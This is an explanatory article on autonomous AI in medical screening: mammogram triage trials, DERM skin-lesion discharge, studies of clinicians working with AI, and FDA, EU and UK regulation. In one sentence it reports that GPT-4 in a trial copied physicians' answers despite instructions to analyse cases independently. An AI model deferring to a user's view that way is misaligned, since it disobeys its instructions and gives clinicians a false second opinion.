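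Software can take over some mammogram reading without being as good as a radiologist overall. In a 2022 test on old mammograms, Vara's software alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist. When the software decided only the clearest cases and radiologists read the others with its help, sensitivity rose to 89.8% and specificity to 94.4%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*.

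### What Vara's software may report

Vara (2026), a Berlin company, announced its certificate on 2 September. At least one radiologist must still read every examination that its software does not class as clearly normal. One could be enough, because Vara also holds a certificate for software that acts as an independent second reader. If the software closed 57 of every 100 examinations and was the second reader for the other 43, radiologists would do 43 readings instead of the 200 needed when two of them read every examination. None of the studies described below tested that combination.

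Vara attributes the certificate more to ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), the system that monitors the software, than to the software's accuracy. ATMON sets each site's operating point and tracks its cancer detection and recall rates, changes in the X-ray machines, and the state of the software. Vara's announcement does not give the limits beyond which a site returns to full radiologist reading.

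Sites need this kind of monitoring. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect care, they found a shift in the data and had to reset the threshold. But ATMON can't directly detect a cancer in a mammogram that nobody reads, and a site could miss several cancers before its detection rate fell by more than chance could explain.

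### What PRAIM tested

PRAIM covered 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged some examinations as normal, and its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they cleared an examination it had scored as highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women with it. Stefan Bunk, one of the paper's authors, is Vara's co-founder and chief technology officer.

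The radiologists could see the "normal" tags before choosing whether to use the software for an examination. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and switched to their usual one for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis with one that corrected for this. The correction is reasonable, since the bias worked against the software, but much of the reported advantage depends on the statistical model. Before correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it.

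A bigger problem is that PRAIM did not test autonomous reporting, since two radiologists read the mammograms in both groups. Vara has also said that PRAIM made its second-reader certificate possible, but the study did not test that use either.

The paper includes a calculation of what would have happened if nobody had read the 262,055 examinations (56.7%) that the software tagged as normal. Radiologists found cancer in 45 of them, or about one in 5,800. Without those readings, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

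Most of that higher detection rate came from the safety net, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and none of it came from leaving mammograms unread. A programme could use the safety net while radiologists continued to read every mammogram. For every 100,000 women screened, leaving the tagged examinations unread would have missed about ten cancers that radiologists found, spared about 650 women a false alarm and saved radiologists 113,000 readings. The share of reading time saved would be smaller than the share of readings saved, because radiologists already read tagged examinations faster (39 seconds on average, against 67 for the others).

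The true number of missed cancers may be higher than 45. In the comparison group, radiologists found cancer in 25 of 107,164 tagged examinations. In the software group, they found it in 20 of 154,891, where the same rate would have given about 36. The difference could just about be chance, or a result of how radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software. It could also mean that radiologists looked less carefully at mammograms tagged "normal".

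### Cancers in the unread mammograms

AITIC, a trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to testing autonomous reporting. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes its design. A program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and reported those scoring 1 to 7 as normal. Two radiologists read the rest with the program's help. Every examination also had ordinary double reading, so no woman depended on the software alone.

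The strategy using the software left 19,917 examinations unread by radiologists and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for ordinary double reading. It also recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, too large an increase to meet the trial's target. The extra cancers again came from examinations that radiologists read with the software's help. The unread examinations contained 11 cancers that ordinary double reading had found.

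Nine of those 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin slices. Based on the trial's workload figures, the software missed a cancer in about one in 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations and one in 5,400 unread standard mammograms. The rate for standard mammograms is close to PRAIM's but is based on only two cancers. Vara has certification for both types of image, but did not specify in its announcement whether autonomous reporting covers both. A programme that uses tomosynthesis should ask for separate tomosynthesis results.

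Other researchers have taken old mammograms that software would have left unread and counted the cancers in them. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (Lång, Dustler and colleagues, 2020) used 9,581 examinations from Malmö, Sweden. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* used a sample of 13,896 examinations with extra cancer cases. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a newer Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations.

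| Study | Examinations left unread | Radiologist-detected cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Malmö, strict threshold | 19.1% | 0 of 68 |
| Malmö, looser threshold | 53.0% | 7 of 68 (10.3%) |
| Norway, enriched sample | 54% | 15 of 949 (1.6%) |
| PRAIM | 56.7% | 45 of 2,881 (1.6%) |
| Córdoba | 63.6% | 11 of 198 (5.6%) |
| Norway, tomosynthesis | about 70% | 2.7% |

Among the studies that left more than half of the examinations unread, the share of cancers missed varies more than sixfold, and it does not rise steadily with the share unread. A screening programme therefore can't assume that different software, or another version of the same software, will match PRAIM's result. In Malmö, no cancers were missed at the strict threshold, but there were only 68 cancers, so the true miss rate could still be about 5%.

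Software can miss obvious tumours as well as faint ones. In the Malmö study, an early version of Transpara missed seven cancers, six of which a panel of radiologists judged clearly visible. Three of the seven measured 20 mm, but another three were small and of a type with an excellent prognosis. Six of the women had dense breasts.

*The Impact of Dense Breasts on the Stage of Breast Cancer* describes a study in which software would have cut radiologists' workload by almost 40% but missed four of 459 cancers. Whether such misses are acceptable is partly for the women concerned to decide. In an accompanying editorial, Philpotts suggested that women would not accept cancers missed by software.

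### Cancers that appear between screenings

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, show what screening missed. In the enriched Norwegian sample, 74 of 305 interval cancers (24.3%) were in women whose mammograms the software would have left unread by clinicians.

Autonomous reporting would have added 15 missed cancers in the Norwegian sample, the ones that radiologists found. The women with the other 74 had already received a clear result from ordinary screening. Many interval cancers are impossible to see at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers and found no sign of cancer in 41% and a clear miss in 17%.

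After radiologists stop reading some of a programme's mammograms, the interval cancers will also include some that a radiologist would have caught. Someone will have to read the original images to tell these cancers from the others.

MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, measured interval cancers in a more cautious design. Researchers assigned over 100,000 women either to ordinary double reading or to screening in which software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. With about 50,000 women in each group, that is roughly 80 cancers versus 90, a difference that could be due to chance.

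Readings fell from 109,692 to 61,248, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. MASAI is therefore good evidence for dropping the second reader of low-risk mammograms, but it did not test removing both readers. Jessie Gommers, the trial's first author, said that it "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

England's EDITH trial will also replace only one reader, the second, with software, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026). The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

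### Can a screening programme use the certificate yet?

A European certificate does not override a country's screening rules. The German programme, which uses Vara's software widely, follows a binding national guideline. Eisemann and colleagues describe reading by two radiologists as a requirement there. Unless that has changed since their study, German clinics could not leave mammograms unread by radiologists. The Next Web reports that guidelines bar autonomous reporting for some of Vara's customers, but does not name the countries.

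When Vara announced the certificate, it said screening programmes would not adopt autonomous reporting immediately, and it named none that had started. It expects the certificate to make larger prospective studies possible. The Córdoba researchers want programmes to add automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the software before they leave mammograms unread by radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

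### How DERM discharges skin patients

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, is further along. When a family doctor in Britain suspects skin cancer, the patient joins an urgent pathway that should give an answer within 28 days. At clinics that use DERM, staff photograph the lesion using a smartphone with a magnifying lens. The software labels the lesion as one of several cancers, a pre-cancerous or atypical lesion, or benign. If more than one label fits, DERM gives the most serious.

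If the software labels a lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist seeing the photograph. The patient receives the result and advice to seek help if the lesion changes. A dermatologist reviews the other cases remotely. This is autonomous normal reporting, with one safeguard that mammography lacks, because patients can often see a mole change but can't see a small breast tumour.

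DERM holds a European certificate in Class III, the highest risk class and one above Vara's. In May 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS, recommended using DERM for three years while the company and hospitals gather more evidence. NICE's committee had first wanted more research before any such use, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

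NHS England advises hospitals to consider having a clinician check DERM's results at first, and says they can move to autonomous use once they are confident in how it works locally. Some NHS organisations were already using DERM to discharge patients autonomously when NICE published its recommendation, according to Health Tech Digital, a trade publication.

### How many skin cancers does DERM miss?

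NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) gives the company's results from NHS clinics between 2020 and 2023. DERM's sensitivity was 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma, the most dangerous of the common types. Missing one melanoma in 20 would be serious if DERM labelled all of those lesions benign, but some may have received another suspicious label and still reached a dermatologist.

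The company collected data on 85,955 lesions, but it could calculate sensitivity using only the 27,747 that had been assessed by a recent version of the software and had a usable final outcome. If DERM wrongly discharges a patient with cancer, the case counts as a miss only if someone later finds the cancer.

The table shows roughly what would happen to 1,000 urgent referrals, assuming that 6% of patients have cancer and a quarter have lesions unsuitable for DERM. It uses the 97% sensitivity and the 42% real-world specificity from the company's economic model.

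| | Cancer | Not cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable for DERM | 15 | 235 |
| DERM passes to a dermatologist | 43.6 | 409 |
| DERM discharges | 1.4 | 296 |

DERM would discharge about 30% of all patients, which matches NHS England's estimate. About one in 220 of those discharged would have cancer, compared with one in 5,800 of the mammograms tagged normal in PRAIM. Much of the gap is because cancer is about ten times as common among these skin patients as in PRAIM. Skin cancers also vary greatly in how dangerous they are, so the two rates don't measure equal harm.

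A fairer comparison is with the dermatologist who would otherwise have looked at the lesion. In one study, DERM detected 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists reading photographs detected 97.0%. The difference appears to be two cancers out of about 67, which is too few to show which is better. DERM cleared about 73% of harmless lesions and the dermatologists cleared about 72%. In another study, DERM detected 96.0% of cancers and dermatologists seeing patients in person detected 93.8%, but DERM cleared only 45.0% of harmless lesions, compared with 77.4% for the dermatologists.

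NICE reasonably concluded that no evidence showed DERM to be less sensitive than a dermatologist, but neither study tested whether the two were equivalent. The independent reviewers who advised NICE estimated that if DERM alone detected 95% of cancers, adding a clinician's check would raise this to about 98%. But the check also removes much of the saving. Reviewers at two hospital trusts overruled 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed.

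### Patients who still need a dermatologist

DERM can't assess lesions under hair or nails, on mucous membranes, or on the palms and soles. Palm and sole lesions are more common among Black and Asian patients and carry a higher risk of cancer, so these patients gain less from faster results.

A benign label also leaves some patients without a diagnosis. DERM recognises only a few types of benign lesion, so a patient with a painful inflammatory condition may have to wait for a routine appointment to get a diagnosis that a dermatologist could have made at the first visit. A dermatologist who sees the patient in person can also check the rest of the skin for cancers the family doctor missed, although the experts who advised NICE said clinics are currently too busy to do this.

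The evidence is weakest for people with black or brown skin. One of the two comparison studies had no Black participants, and in the other they made up 1% of patients. Skin Analytics' newer data include no missed cancers in people with black or brown skin, but there are few cases because skin cancer is much rarer in these groups. The company says that DERM's certification allows it to discharge patients of every skin type. NICE and NHS England still want a clinician to review every result for people with black or brown skin throughout the three years.

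## Does a clinician checking the software make the result better?

NICE asked for a clinician to review DERM's results for some patients, on the assumption that a second look makes those patients safer. That is true only if the clinician corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose the software is wrong in a share e of cases, and the clinician corrects a share k of those errors but overturns a share r of the correct results. The check raises accuracy if k × e is larger than r × (1 − e). If the software is right 95% of the time and the clinician corrects half its errors, the check lowers accuracy once the clinician overturns more than 2.6% of the correct results.

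The argument for removing clinician review is that clinicians who reject correct results and accept incorrect ones take up time and make the outcome worse, and that better software leaves them fewer errors to catch. The argument for keeping it is that clinicians know the patient's history, can take responsibility for the decision, and can notice failures that the software can't detect, such as an unreadable photograph it has accepted.

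### Doctors and language models

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then could change their answer after seeing one from CORA, a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time.

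| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians alone made 215 errors, the physicians with CORA made 128, and CORA alone would have made 92. The physicians caught about a third of CORA's errors, but they also got 67 questions wrong that CORA had right. In 61 of those, they had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's correct one.

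CORA's citations may have made its errors harder to catch. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they judged that at least one did. Physicians already inclined to switch may have judged the citations more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

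Earlier trials used GPT-4 and written case descriptions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave 50 physicians either the model or their usual resources. Those with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, while the model alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

A more structured process helped in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial in which GPT-4 compared its own assessment with the physician's and commented on where they disagreed. The 70 physicians scored 85% if they saw the model's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% without the model. The model alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. Neither figure differed significantly from the physicians' scores with the model, so a well-designed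 process may close most of the gap between physicians and the model, but it did not produce a result clearly better than the model's own.

### Radiologists and image software

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test with images, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 radiologists to read old chest X-rays from Stanford, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without the software's estimates of how likely certain findings were. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference standard. The software was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but seeing its estimates did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

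The radiologists did not ignore the software, because their estimates moved towards its own. They did better when it was confident that a finding was absent and worse when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

log(final odds) = b × (log of the software's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Someone who combined the two perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1. The best-fitting values were 0.26 and 0.88, so the radiologists gave the software much too little weight. For example, suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, and the software supplies independent evidence that should multiply the odds by ten. The chance should rise to 71%, but with the fitted weights it rises to only about 35%.

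The radiologists also treated the software's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same film. Suppose the software gives a 30% chance of a finding that is present in 10% of films. Taken alone, that score suggests the finding is more likely than average. But if the radiologist has already seen a shadow and put the chance at 60%, the same score may be a reason to lower that estimate, because the software would usually score such a film higher. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a reader who overlooks this would adjust their estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

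Other experiments found that clinicians trusted the software too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI system's. The first ten ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
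|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% of the 40 mammograms right and very experienced ones about 71%. Copying every suggestion would get 70% right, so even the best group barely improved on that. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, however, so the experiment can't show how well the radiologists would have done without one.

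Experience did more to protect readers from the software's errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers and 20 brain scans. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of scans unremarkable without a false aneurysm mark from the software, but only 23.3% with one. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable in both cases.

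### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

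In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers describe an October 2026 update covering 420 papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the data, and the researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average can't predict what would happen in a particular clinic.

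Radiologists usually get better results with software than without it, which is the relevant comparison for a hospital where a radiologist will read every film anyway. A hospital thinking of removing the radiologist needs to know whether the radiologist improves the software's results, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### What clinicians still contribute

Some of the best evidence for keeping people involved comes from routine care. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists using software detected 80.5% of breast cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial had no group screened by software alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement depended on the radiologists.

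Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at an American hospital system that introduced software to flag blood clots in the lungs. They analysed 117,063 scans, including some from before the software arrived. When the software found no clot, radiologists disagreed in about 3% of cases, and they were probably right in many of them. A pooled estimate they cite puts the sensitivity of such software at 88% and its specificity at 86%. At those rates, if 15% of patients had a clot, about 2.4% of the scans the software cleared would contain one. The software was built for triage, and hospitals would probably miss many clots if no radiologist read the scans it cleared.

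The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results in the first year but only 12% in the second. They may have learned when the software was right, or they may have stopped questioning it. Death rates hardly changed after they started using the software, but that is too crude a measure to show which explanation is right.

Follow-up scans don't show whether the radiologist or the software was right either. Among patients whose radiologist had diagnosed a clot when the software had found none, 54% of repeat scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the software. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot. Only 3.8% of all patients scanned with the software had a repeat scan.

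A clinician's signature also identifies who is responsible for the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that without it, responsibility is spread among the developer, the hospital and the users. That is a reason to name a responsible person, but naming one doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate. The signature does little to protect the patient if the radiologist is unlikely to notice the software's errors.

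### Dividing the cases

Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard AI researcher, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argue that software and radiologists should do separate jobs. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three arrangements from their 2025 editorial. In the first, software prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, before the radiologist interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist interprets the images first and the software writes the report or suggests follow-up. In the third, which they call case allocation, software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

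Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the chest X-ray experiment, called case allocation "the most promising approach" in an interview with Radiology Today. He has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

Autonomous normal reporting is a form of case allocation. Autonomous eye screening instead divides the work by question. The software decides who needs a specialist, and the specialist decides on treatment. At Stanford, Dow and colleagues considered having a specialist reread the positive results first. This would add a check, but a specialist rereading these results couldn't find disease that the software had missed.

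Agarwal and colleagues calculated how to divide cases between radiologists and software for one finding, a cloudy area in the lung. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10. They found that the software should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. Even if a miss is extremely costly, they found that radiologists should read only 51% of the films, mostly without seeing the software's estimate. Software that had to rule out every important finding could report far fewer films on its own, as ChestLink's Danish and Finnish results show.

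The October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some indirect support for separate roles, because it found better results in experiments where people and AI divided the labour. But this included giving them different parts of the same task, which is closer to the first two arrangements than to case allocation. The researchers also call this part of their analysis exploratory, because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

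Case allocation works only if the software's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. In the Malmö mammography study, most of the cancers that the software scored as low-risk were clearly visible to radiologists. Sharing doubtful cases would not have helped the women with these cancers, because the software had not classed their mammograms as doubtful.

### Signing a draft report

Report-drafting products reverse the second arrangement by showing the radiologist a complete draft, possibly before the radiologist has formed an opinion. The experiments suggest that radiologists may leave errors in the draft or change parts that were right.

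None of these experiments tested drafting products in use. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a language model's standard answer scored 5.0 percentage points higher than those without it, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher. Both differences could be due to chance.

Asking the radiologist to read first would protect their independence, but it would lose much of the time that drafting is supposed to save. It may not improve accuracy either. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the model's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who gave their own opinion first. When physicians answered first, the model seemed to copy their answers, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. Software given the doctor's opinion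 may therefore be a poor second reader.

Radiologists who mostly sign drafts may also lose some of the skill they need to check them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of doctors who began using AI routinely in colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% after it. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may also have changed.

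As with ECG printouts, a low correction rate could mean either that the drafts were good or that the checking was poor. A hospital could test this by adding known errors to some drafts and comparing the signed reports with unaided readings of the same films.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

Most of these studies used old cases with known answers, and the participants' decisions affected no patient. The mix of cases was also often unrealistic. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer, whereas only about six women in 1,000 had cancer in PRAIM. Readers probably search differently when they expect disease in half the images than when they expect it in almost none. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were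 wrong, far more than would be acceptable in a product in use. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but each might be harder to catch because the reader would have more reason to trust the software.

Short experiments may also underestimate what people can learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that many experiments give participants too little chance to adapt to the AI. A radiologist who finds out each week which of the software's alerts were wrong might learn when to overrule it. But clinicians rarely get this feedback on negative results, because most patients with clear scans get no follow-up.

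The chest X-ray experiment is harder to dismiss as artificial, because its radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. For any given film, half of the radiologists also had the patient's clinical history, and the software's estimates did not help them either.

Even if every result carried over, software that outperforms the doctors using it could still be unsafe alone. CORA did better than the physicians who used it but still got one question in eight wrong. The chest X-ray software had an area under the curve of 0.85, which means that, given one film with a finding and one without, it would score the film without the finding higher about 15% of the time. If human checking works poorly, that is a reason to improve or remove it, but only the software's own results in the patients it will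 clear can show whether it is safe without a human check.

Overall accuracy also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors. In PRAIM, radiologists reading the mammograms that the software had tagged normal raised about 65 false alarms for every cancer they found, which lowered overall accuracy. Those readings were still worth doing if finding one of those cancers justifies that many false alarms and about 11,300 readings.

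## Why did regulators permit it, and on what conditions?

In 2018, the FDA compared the IDx-DR software with the care patients were getting. About half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year, according to the FDA (2018), and the software would let a primary care clinic test them. The clinics it was meant for had nobody who could read the photographs, so the FDA did not have to decide whether a clinician's check would improve the software's results.

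### The FDA's reasoning about IDx-DR

IDx applied to the FDA on 12 January 2018 and received authorisation 89 days later. The FDA had already given the software breakthrough status, so it advised IDx closely on the evidence.

The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, lists three risks. A false positive could lead to unnecessary procedures, a false negative could delay treatment, and an operator could submit photographs too poor to use. The benefits were easier access to screening and earlier treatment that might save sight.

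The FDA considered false negatives the main danger but thought the software accurate enough to make them uncommon. It also noted that retinopathy progresses slowly, so the next screening would be another chance to find missed disease. It expected eye doctors to find some missed cases at the yearly visits that patients were supposed to continue. It saw little harm in a false positive, which led only to an eye examination that the patient should have been having every year anyway.

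The point about slow progression fits the trial, where almost all the disease the software missed was at the lowest level that counted. But a later test helps mainly if the disease has become easier to see, because the software rarely gives a different result for an unchanged eye.

The expectation that patients will see an eye doctor is harder to defend, because it conflicts with the reason for authorising the software. The people who gain most from the software are those who don't see an eye doctor, so if it misses a case, no later visit will catch it. In its public announcement, the FDA said patients would still need a complete eye examination at 40, at 60 and whenever they had symptoms, which is far less often than the yearly visits it relies on in its summary.

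The decision is still reasonable, because most of the patients the software misses who have no other eye care would have gone undiagnosed without it too. The FDA's view of false positives is right for the individual patient, but it leaves out that needless referrals take specialists' time away from people who have the disease.

### Who should not have the test

The authorisation covers adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, photographed with the Topcon NW400 camera. In its announcement, the FDA also excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent loss of vision, and anyone who had had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. It excluded pregnant women because retinopathy can worsen very quickly in pregnancy. These exclusions follow from the FDA's reasoning, because a repeat screening in 12 months would not protect someone whose disease may advance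 within weeks.

The clinic has to apply these limits. IDx-DR analyses only the photographs, according to Innolitics, so it has no information about whether a patient is pregnant or has had laser treatment.

The limit to one camera makes sense for a similar reason. The trial measured the software's accuracy with that camera, and a different lens or sensor could change what the software detects. The label also warns that people with diabetes may be at higher risk of glaucoma and should have an eye care provider check for it.

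### Six conditions for the whole category

The authorisation created a new category, the "retinal diagnostic software device", and attached six conditions, called special controls, that any later product in the category must also meet. The FDA added them to the federal regulations in January 2022, in *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022). eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* gives the full text.

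| Special control | What the maker must do | How IDx met it |
|---|---|---|
| Software documentation | Analyse the hazards, describe the algorithm, set minimum camera specifications, and plan for cyberattacks and component failures | Specified photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, among other things |
| Clinical data | Measure accuracy in realistic conditions, with confidence intervals, and test whether results vary with the operator or camera | The 900-person trial and a repeat-testing study of 24 people |
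| Training | Provide a programme for taking good photographs | A four-hour course |
| Human factors testing | Show that the training works | Novices had to get usable photographs from at least 80% of people, and got them from 96% |
| Change protocol | Define how large a software change could affect safety or effectiveness | Agreed to make a new submission before selling a version with such a change |
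| Labelling | Give instructions, accuracy figures and warnings | Warnings about other diseases, follow-up and poor photographs |

The clinical data rule also bars makers from treating several samples from one patient as independent without good reason. A person's two eyes often have similar disease, so testing both eyes of 1,000 patients does not provide 2,000 independent results. A maker that ignored this would report confidence intervals that were too narrow.

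None of the six controls sets a minimum accuracy. IDx's accuracy targets took account of what the FDA required at the time, but the regulation does not include those targets. The FDA can therefore accept other targets from other companies.

The special controls also don't require anyone to measure accuracy after the product goes on sale. A maker has to show in a trial that novice operators can take good photographs, but it doesn't have to check whether they still can three years later in a clinic that screens two patients a week. The software must come with a warning that follow-up is critical, but the clinic doesn't have to show that it has anywhere to refer people. The controls cover the product thoroughly but hardly cover the service around it, which largely determines whether a positive result leads to treatment.

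### How EyeArt and AEYE-DS followed

Once the category existed, other companies no longer needed the De Novo route. According to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*, IDx-DR became a predicate, an existing device to which companies can compare their own under a simpler procedure called 510(k). The new device must be "substantially equivalent" to the predicate in intended use, technology and test performance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

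AEYE Health submitted AEYE-DS on 25 April 2022 and the FDA found it equivalent on 10 November, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K221183*. EyeArt falls under the same regulation and special controls, according to Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0*. Devices could differ in some ways and still be found equivalent. EyeArt, for example, gives an extra result for sight-threatening disease.

Both companies still had to run their own trials, because the special controls require clinical data. A company changing its own product may need less clinical data. For a modified version of IDx-DR, its maker argued that the changes did not affect clinical performance and referred the FDA to the original trial.

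Comparing new devices with an existing one gives makers little reason to do more than match it. That may be why iPredict-DR could enter the market in 2026 with about the same accuracy as IDx-DR. The need to show equivalence also keeps new devices close to the original's purpose. A glaucoma program would fit the category's definition, but its maker would have trouble arguing that it had the same intended use as a test for diabetic retinopathy.

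### What a European certificate covers

In Europe, a notified body, not a government agency, decides whether ChestLink or Vara's mammogram software may go on sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations that governments have approved to assess devices. When the maker of a Class IIb product applies, the notified body examines the maker's quality system and technical evidence, then issues a certificate that lets the maker apply the CE mark and sell across the EU.

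Outsiders learn much less about the reasoning behind these decisions in the EU than in the United States. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and Class III devices, but not for Class IIb software. Vara has not said which notified body assessed its product, according to The Next Web.

For ChestLink, the public evidence at the time of certification came from Oxipit. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* repeats the company's statement that the software had processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites with 99% sensitivity and "no clinically relevant errors". The claim about errors is hard to assess without knowing who looked for them and what they counted as relevant. In the later Finnish study, the software missed a significant finding in one of every 189 films it cleared. If it had cleared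 only a tenth of the 500,000 X-rays at that rate, it would have made about 265 such errors. Oxipit may have judged such errors irrelevant, but a published assessment would have shown whether it did.

The certificate also leaves each country free to require a human report. The Medical Device Regulation governs which products companies may sell, and leaves the organisation and delivery of health care to national law. Germany and the Netherlands can therefore keep their requirements for human readers without disputing that the software is safe to sell. Some of these rules predate any autonomous product. The Next Web pointed out that the people who write breast screening guidelines had no such product to make rules about until September 2026.

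### Britain's rules depend on radiation

British hospitals may use DERM to discharge some skin patients without a dermatologist's review, but they may not let ChestLink report X-rays on its own. This is largely because of radiation law. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require a person trained and authorised by the employer to record a clinical evaluation of each medical exposure. Because this must be a person, software can help with the evaluation but can't be responsible for it.

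The regulations cover X-rays and mammograms but not photographs of the skin or the retina, which involve no ionising radiation. They would therefore be an obstacle to Vara's autonomous mode but not to the English proposal to let software read eye photographs first.

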